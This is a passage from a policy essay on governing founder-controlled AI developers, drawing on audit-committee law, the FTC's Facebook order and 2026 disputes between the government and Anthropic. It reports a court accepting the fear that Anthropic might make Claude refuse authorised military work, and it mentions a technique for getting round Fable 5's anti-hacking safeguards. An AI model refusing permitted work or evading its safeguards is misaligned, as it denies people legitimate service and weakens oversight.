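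Congress made a different choice for audit committees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars exchanges from listing companies whose audit committees fail its independence test, with no general exemption for controlled companies. Members may not take fees from the company beyond their pay as directors or be affiliated with it, which excludes the controlling shareholder and his executives. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and must give staff a way to complain anonymously about accounting.

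Audit was different because outsiders rely on a company's accounts and the controlling owner may be the person falsifying them. The cable company Adelphia went bankrupt in June 2002, a month before the Act became law. Its founder, John Rigas, and his family controlled most of the votes and had borrowed more than $2 billion for which the company was liable. Its accounts left out the debt, and a jury convicted Rigas of fraud in 2004. Deferring to a majority owner makes sense when he mostly risks his own interests, as with an executive's salary. A dangerous AI model is more like false accounts because people with no vote bear much of the harm, so an AI mandate has good reason to omit the exemption.

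However, the founder still elects the members of the audit committee. The audit committee rule has force partly because other requirements support it. A listed company must file accounts every year that an outside firm has audited and signed, and a federal board inspects those firms. A founder with a compliant audit committee would still need that signature. An AI law could likewise require an approved evaluator's signed opinion before each major release, once evaluators have agreed on standards.

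### The 2019 order against Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already tried to put a check on a controlling founder at Meta. In 2012 Facebook, as the company was then called, settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019 the government alleged that it had broken that settlement, among other ways by misrepresenting what data it shared with outside app developers. Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. A federal judge, Timothy Kelly, approved the settlement in April 2020, and the order lasts at least 20 years. FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains these terms:

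- **A privacy committee** of independent directors meets at least four times a year and hears from management about privacy risks. An independent nominating committee decides who counts as independent, and the board cannot nominate any director without its recommendation.
- **Protection against removal** is written into the company's charter. Shareholders cannot remove a member for good-faith work on the privacy committee, or on a pretext, without two-thirds of all the votes.
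- **An outside assessor** examines the privacy programme every two years and may not rely primarily on management's assurances. The company chooses the assessor, but the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without managers present.
- **Compliance officers** run the programme, and the company can remove them only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees.
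- **Personal certification** by Zuckerberg, every quarter and every year, confirms that the company complies in all material respects and that it knows of no material breach that it has not corrected or disclosed.

The two-thirds rule was designed for Facebook's shareholders. In 2019 the Commission's majority explained that two-thirds was more than Zuckerberg's share of the votes (FTC (2019)). A founder with 60% of the votes would need another 6.7 percentage points, or about one in six of the votes he doesn't hold. The same rule wouldn't constrain Musk at SpaceX, because he controls 82% of the votes.

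The protection is also narrower than the FTC's publicity implied. The FTC fact sheet described committee members as removable without cause only by a supermajority. The charter text covers removal for committee work but not elections, so Zuckerberg can decline to re-elect a member whose term ends. The nominating committee limits whom the board may nominate as a replacement, but its members are directors he elected, and they have no special protection against removal.

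The privacy committee cannot stop a product either. The order requires Facebook to review each new product's privacy risks before launch and record any safeguards it decided against, but Facebook still decides whether to launch. The order also states that it does not alter directors' existing legal duties. The committee was therefore much weaker than the one in the 60% example, which lost despite having a veto.

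Zuckerberg's certification holds him to a lighter duty than British senior managers have. They must take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, whereas he must only avoid certifying something he knows to be untrue. He signs in his official capacity, and he may rely on statements from knowledgeable staff and on summary reports. However, the FTC said that a false certification would expose him to individual civil and criminal penalties, according to *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* by Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group.

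Two of the five FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak. The settlement also resolved claims that Facebook's officers and directors had violated the 2012 order before June 2019 (FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019)), so Zuckerberg faced no personal case over those claims.

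### What happened after the order

In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to begin a proceeding to tighten the order. The allegations in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* rest heavily on the outside assessor's first report, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. The assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, found the "key foundational elements" of the privacy programme in place but concluded that gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work".

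The agency also alleged two sets of false statements to users. Facebook had said apps would stop receiving a person's private data after 90 days without use, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. It had also promised that children using Messenger Kids could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let others into group chats and video calls until July 2019. At a 2024 hearing, Meta's lawyer said the company did "vigorously dispute" the factual allegations (FTC (2024)).

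These allegations are weak evidence about the privacy committee. The Messenger Kids errors ended before the new order took effect, and the problem with apps continued for only about two months afterwards. Protiviti examined a programme in its first six months. The assessment seems to have worked well, since an outsider found weaknesses and the agency received the report in July 2021, but the agency then took almost two years to act on it.

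After the company had operated for three years with a committee that could only receive reports, the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching any new or modified product until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. It also proposed barring Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

Meta has so far kept the proposal from taking effect by disputing who may change the order. It argued that only Judge Kelly's court could do so, because the court had approved the settlement. Kelly disagreed in November 2023. Meta also brought a constitutional challenge, and in March 2024 two courts refused to halt the FTC while that case was pending. The appeals court found none of Meta's five constitutional arguments likely to succeed (Fortune (2024)). The FTC then concluded that it had the power to modify the order (FTC's *Commission Decision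 Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*).

In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's first argument (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). The ruling sent the case back to Judge Kelly, and that July the FTC put its own proceeding on hold. The constitutional suit is also on hold, according to Mealey's *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025).

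Meta renewed its request for an injunction in early 2026 (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government opposed it in April, arguing that Meta knew when it settled that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). At a hearing on 12 November, Meta's lawyer again argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The 2020 order remains in force, but more than three years after the FTC made its allegations, neither the agency nor a court has decided whether Meta broke it.

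Part of this delay comes from using a settlement, which let Meta argue about what it had agreed to and with whom. A statute could specify in advance who may tighten a company's conditions and how quickly courts must hear a challenge. But a founder-controlled company with Meta's legal budget would still litigate, and it could probably keep releasing products in the meantime.

### Tests on owners as well as managers

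Banking law has regulators, rather than the board, judge whether someone is fit to control a bank, even if that person never works there. An American bank regulator can block someone from buying control of a bank if the buyer's competence, experience, integrity or finances make the purchase a danger to depositors or the public. British regulators judge the reputation and financial soundness of anyone who wants 10% or more of a bank's votes.

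A test that applies only to buyers would miss most founders, who have had control since their companies began. British regulators can also object to an existing owner on the same grounds, and can ask a court to order a sale of the shares. Casino regulators in the United States review owners continually. Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts, resigned as chief executive in February 2018 after press reports accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. He sold all his shares the following month, while regulators in Nevada and Massachusetts were still investigating. In 2019 Massachusetts fined the company $35 million but let it keep its licence.

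Wynn held about 12% of his company, and other investors could easily buy his shares. If a founder with 60% of a trillion-dollar AI developer failed a fitness test, a forced sale would be slow and might hand control to someone worse. Suspending his votes would be more practical. The holders of the other 40% would then choose the directors, and he would keep the economic value of his shares. Even for this step, a regulator would need strong evidence of misconduct, such as lying to officials or punishing whistleblowers. A founder's poor judgement about AI risk would be much harder to prove.

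### Five ways to bind a controlling founder

Lawmakers could also leave the founder's votes alone and restrict what he can do with them.

| Design | The founder's likely way round it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members must be independent of him | He picks sympathisers with no formal tie | Give each member one long term, so that nobody needs his vote again |
| Other shareholders elect or remove the members | He proposes candidates who promise investors faster growth | Give members a written duty to put safety first |
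| A regulator must approve appointments | He leaves seats empty or proposes weak candidates | Stop major releases while a seat is vacant |
| The company must report overrulings to the regulator | He settles disputes privately, so that nobody records a refusal | Let each member report directly, and require reasons for any resignation |
| The law puts duties on him as controller | He acts through other people or treats fines as a cost | Cover anyone whose instructions the directors usually follow, and allow the suspension of votes |

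Other countries have tried the second design. Israeli listed companies must generally have external directors, who must win most of the votes cast by shareholders other than the controller. Britain has a softer version for companies with a controlling shareholder. The outside shareholders vote separately on independent directors, but if they reject a candidate, the company can propose the same person again after 90 days. The candidate then needs only a simple majority of all the votes, which a founder with 60% can provide alone.

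Outside shareholders do use veto power when they have it. A 2011 Israeli reform let them veto the pay of controlling shareholders and their relatives. *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2020) found that the reform reduced this pay, and that some of the executives resigned or worked for little or nothing when outsiders would probably have refused to approve their pay. At Facebook's 2019 annual meeting, 68% of the shareholders other than Zuckerberg voted to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, Open MIC reported, but his votes defeated the proposal.

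But outside shareholders and the founder want opposite things on pay, while both may want to go ahead with a risky and profitable release. The second design could make a developer less careful. Anthropic created its Trust to give power to people with no financial stake, and a rule that moved seats to ordinary investors would work against that. A law could avoid this by accepting a body like the Trust in place of a shareholder vote.

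Regulators' involvement in appointments is more familiar. Under Meta's August 2026 settlement over harm to children, for example, an independent auditor chosen jointly by the company and a committee of 29 states will check Meta's compliance. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) lists age checks, default time limits and other product rules among the terms, but no board committee. Officials who help make appointments may favour their political allies, so letting them reject the founder's candidates is safer than letting them choose the candidates.

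Auditing again offers a model for reporting overrulings. If an outside auditor tells a listed company's board that managers have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send the SEC its own report, whether or not it resigns. This rule places almost no burden on a careful company, but it has no effect if the regulator cannot act on the report.

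The last design addresses a weakness of corporate fines. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October 2026 after a jury found that it had misled users, partly about data privacy. Meta will appeal. Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of the shares, so he would bear under $5 billion of the fine. The other owners would bear the rest, although they could never have outvoted him. American securities law already makes people who control a company liable for its violations unless they acted in good faith and did not induce them. An AI statute could forbid a controlling shareholder from using his votes to override a refusal by the committee, and penalize him personally if he did.

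No single design is enough, but the 60% example suggests where to start. The founder's strongest power in that example was removing members, and stricter rules on independence would not have taken it away. Suppose the law gave each member one six-year term and let the founder remove a member early only with the regulator's consent. He could still choose the general and the economist. But once they had refused the release, he would have to persuade them, improve the model or justify their removal to the regulator. Members could change their minds without losing their seats, though three firm sympathisers might still approve everything for six years.

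### Whether the rule would narrow the gap

Such a mandate would take the most power from Zuckerberg and Musk, and it could also narrow the competitive gap between their companies and rivals that already have checks. In the two-company game, a careful company earned 4 while its founder-controlled rival earned 10. If the law made both keep real committees, each would earn 8.

That result depends on the founder's committee being able to say no. If he fills it with people who never will, his company pays for some meetings and still earns almost 10, while the careful company still earns 4. The careful company might even do worse than before the law, because customers and researchers who prefer careful companies would find it harder to tell the two apart once both could advertise an independent committee.

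Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and SpaceX has rockets and satellites, so either could survive a delayed model more comfortably than OpenAI or Anthropic. Zuckerberg and Musk might resist the rule mainly because they value control for its own sake, rather than because of the financial cost. Founders with secure control can also choose caution when investors want speed, and a committee that answered to those investors would take away that freedom. A mandate should therefore let the committee block or delay a release but never force one.

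## What could a mandate cost, and who could misuse it?

Critics' main objections to a governance mandate are that it could burden smaller companies, serve the developers that lobby for it, miss other dangerous developers, and give the government power over AI companies. The last objection has become harder to dismiss since February 2026, when the government began using other powers against Anthropic.

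### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made independent audit committees compulsory, is one of the most studied governance mandates in American law. Most complaints about its cost concern section 404, which requires managers of every public company to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from this second requirement.

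Small companies bear the heaviest burden for their size because much of the work is the same at any company. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, Fox News reported. Some of that gap would exist without the Act, since any audit has fixed costs.

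GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, that year and then generally levelled off. GAO warned that the sample doesn't represent all public companies, and the figure excludes the companies' own staff time.

Researchers can also estimate a rule's cost from how hard companies try to avoid it. If a rule starts at $75 million of public shares and an unusual number of companies stop at $74 million, the growth they give up roughly measures what they think the rule would cost them. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this method to several thresholds and estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. This estimate reflects the cost as the people running the company see it, so it may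 include their loss of freedom as well as fees.

Some companies left the stock market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, 2009) compared American companies with foreign ones that the Act didn't cover. In the year after it passed, small American companies became more likely to sell themselves to private buyers, but larger ones did not. Other companies "went dark", meaning they stopped filing accounts while their shares went on trading. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributed a spike in these cases largely to the Act. Many of these companies were in trouble and wanted to save money, but at some of them the controlling insiders seem to have wanted less scrutiny.

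The Act had more effect on companies that had not yet listed. Ewens and colleagues explained that much of the expense comes at the start, so listed companies have already paid it. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Gupta Governance Institute, 2022) linked increases in estimated regulatory costs to a 7% fall in the probability that a venture-backed company would list in a given year. Even so, regulation explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of American public companies.

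The rules also had benefits. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used the fact that companies below the $75 million line could delay compliance. He found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress intended, though compliance reduced the market value of small companies. GAO looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among those exempt from the auditor's test, 73% admitted weak controls, compared with 59% of the others. With so few companies, the difference could be due to chance.

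Spending thresholds largely solve this problem for AI, if lawmakers set them high enough. Suppose a safety audit, an internal audit unit and a committee cost $20 million a year, about 90 times GAO's median increase. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion test, which covers three years of spending, would pay about 6% of its yearly AI budget, and one that just met the $10 billion test for the top tier would pay 0.6%. But a company at the $100 million yearly threshold in ARI's blueprint would pay 20%, which might well persuade it to keep its spending below the threshold.

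A mandate could harm a leading developer far more through delay than through fees, and a threshold that exempts smaller developers would not reduce that harm. A mandate based on computing power and spending would at least be harder to escape than Sarbanes-Oxley, whose stock-market rules a company can avoid by going private.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic want a law

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside audits. A month later, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill.

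Companies often have mixed reasons for wanting regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader.

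The kindest explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic want to be careful but would lose too much ground if their rivals were not. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits this, because it would delay Anthropic too. A company that mainly wanted to restrict its rivals should also favour a structural requirement, which would burden OpenAI and Anthropic little and Zuckerberg and Musk a great deal. Accounts of the two companies' proposals mention no such requirement. The companies may think Congress would refuse it, or they may want to stay free to change their own structures.

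A second explanation is that developers want weak rules in place before someone writes strong ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. OpenAI has endorsed parts of a stronger bill.

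There is less evidence that large developers want a barrier to entry. Such a barrier works best when it applies to small companies, and these proposals focus on the largest. The FRONTIER Act could still hurt a well-funded newcomer that had to build a compliance department while trying to catch up.

The draft's override of state law is its clearest benefit to Anthropic, its sponsor. It would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. Under a compromise in ARI's blueprint, a developer that met the federal standard would also satisfy any state rule that was no stricter,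 but states could still set stricter rules.

These motives matter less than the law's provisions. A law can be worth passing even if some of its supporters profit, and Congress can require the audits without adopting the override. Another clause in Anthropic's draft would bar every official except a federal judge from suspending a model. It also looks self-serving, but the events of 2026 give it a better justification than the override has.

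### Developers outside the law

A threshold based on computing power will miss more models as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and the developer would fall outside most of the bills. ARI acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect proxy. It proposed that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

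This gap is less serious than it sounds, because the companies that spend most will probably be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability. A mandate on them would cover that model and give everyone else some time to prepare for the cheaper copies, which it wouldn't cover.

A committee's vote before release matters more for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. But a foreign developer can publish weights without any such vote. American law could set conditions on foreign companies that sell in the United States, as European law does for American companies, though it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in Hangzhou.

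Opponents of regulation say that competition with China makes this gap decisive. If American developers wait for committees and verifiers while Chinese ones do not, they argue, a rival government and less careful companies will end up with the most powerful models. In the two-company game, the American developers would be the bound company that earns 4. This argument is strong if the race is close and the checks are slow. But most of the duties discussed here, such as audits, reporting lines and protection for staff, would hardly delay a model. A developer with poor internal controls is also easier to steal from, and theft would help China more than a few weeks' delay. In June 2026 the Trump administration took two of the country's strongest models off the market for over two weeks, so even a government committed to winning the race sometimes puts something else first.

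### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its usage restrictions except those on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, or declare the company a "supply chain risk" (Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

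The government said it made Anthropic's supply chain designation because the military must be free to use what it buys, and private suppliers should not dictate its operations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon had given Anthropic's engagement with the press as the reason for raising its risk level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

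But the Pentagon had made two designations under two statutes, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude to refuse authorised work. They wrote that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the question was what it does, "not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

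The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work, including work its contractors do for it, but not from the rest of the government's work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

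The case is an awkward precedent for anyone designing a fitness test. A good governance check might lead a developer to refuse to build a surveillance tool, and two appeals judges found that a similar refusal could lawfully count against a company.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

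Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that rival models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department makes independent assessments. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said the law required no review. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global (2026)).

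Lutnick based the order on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Nobody had used export law to control access to an AI model before, and the Commerce Department's published opinions since 2009 had treated remote use of software as outside its reach (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but saw no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

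Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose them (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's commitments are reasonable ones to ask of a developer, but the government obtained them through a private letter and a shutdown, with no statute defining the danger or the remedy. OpenAI also held back its GPT-5.6 model in June at the government's request.

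### A regulator the president can dismiss

For ninety years, Congress could shield a regulator from this kind of politics by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ended that on 29 June 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. One of those members was Rebecca Slaughter, who had dissented from the Facebook settlement. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

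The reasoning covers any body that issues binding rules for private companies, judges their cases or sues them on the government's behalf. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of an AI licensing commission would almost certainly be in the same position, and a new agency could hardly claim a history like the Federal Reserve's. The FRONTIER Act would give the powers it creates to Commerce Department officials, whom the president could dismiss anyway.

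Congress can still use weaker tools. It can require Senate confirmation, set procedures that the regulator must follow, or demand a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If each party held some of the seats, a commission with a supermajority rule would need a vote from the president's opponents to act. The Congressional Research Service warned that such rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

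### Limits on the government's power

The AI bills try to limit officials in other ways. Under ARI's blueprint, a senior official named in the statute could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The table compares how this and other safeguards would apply to the June suspension.

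| Safeguard | What it would have changed in June | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge approves the order first | Lutnick would have had to show his evidence before the shutdown | It is slow in an emergency, and judges often defer on national security |
| The order lapses after 72 hours without a court filing | The suspension would have ended on 15 June, or a judge would have examined it | Three days offline can still frighten a company |
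| Fixed criteria in the statute | Lutnick would have had to name a listed harm | Nobody can list every danger in advance |
| Licensed private verifiers assess the model | The finding would have come from outside the government | The government licenses them, and developers usually pay them |
| A commission votes by supermajority | One secretary could not have acted alone | Vacancies could stop all enforcement |

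Court review and fixed criteria work best together. In the Pentagon cases, two courts reached opposite results in the same dispute, partly because the two statutes set different legal tests. A judge can't protect a company much if the law lets an official act on any reasonable fear. Private verifiers add a second opinion, though ARI doubted that enough independent ones exist yet. ARI would have government examiners do all the work at first, and later pair a verifier chosen by the developer with one assigned by the government.

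### Which objections apply only to licences

Compliance costs and gaps in coverage are objections to every kind of mandate, including a simple statute enforced with fines. High thresholds largely answer the objection about cost but slightly widen the gaps. The self-interest objection applies to particular clauses, which lawmakers can remove.

The danger of government leverage depends on how much discretion officials have. A statute could require an independent committee with a vote on major releases, define independence precisely, and leave enforcement to the courts. An official who disliked the company would then have little to threaten it with, except perhaps a lawsuit over whether a committee member qualified as independent. A licensing requirement would give officials more leverage, because they could withhold the licence. A fitness test would give them the most discretion, because a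 word like "integrity" can cover almost any conduct.

The riskiest term in the specimen licence bans new releases until the regulator approves a successor to the accountable executive. An official could reject one candidate after another until the company proposed one of the official's allies. Congress could allow rejection only for proven acts, such as lying to a regulator, and make approval automatic if the regulator gave no written reasons for rejection within 30 days. These limits would not stop informal pressure. Companies might quietly withdraw candidates before a formal decision, as British banks can, which would hide any political interference.

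Even without a licensing requirement, developers would still be exposed to government action. The government excluded Anthropic in February and suspended its models in June using procurement and export laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A narrow AI statute could make developers safer if it also stopped officials from using those older laws to bypass its limits. The clause in Anthropic's draft attempts this, but it would also prevent the government from suspending a dangerous model quickly if the judge were slow or the harm fell just short of the bill's threshold.
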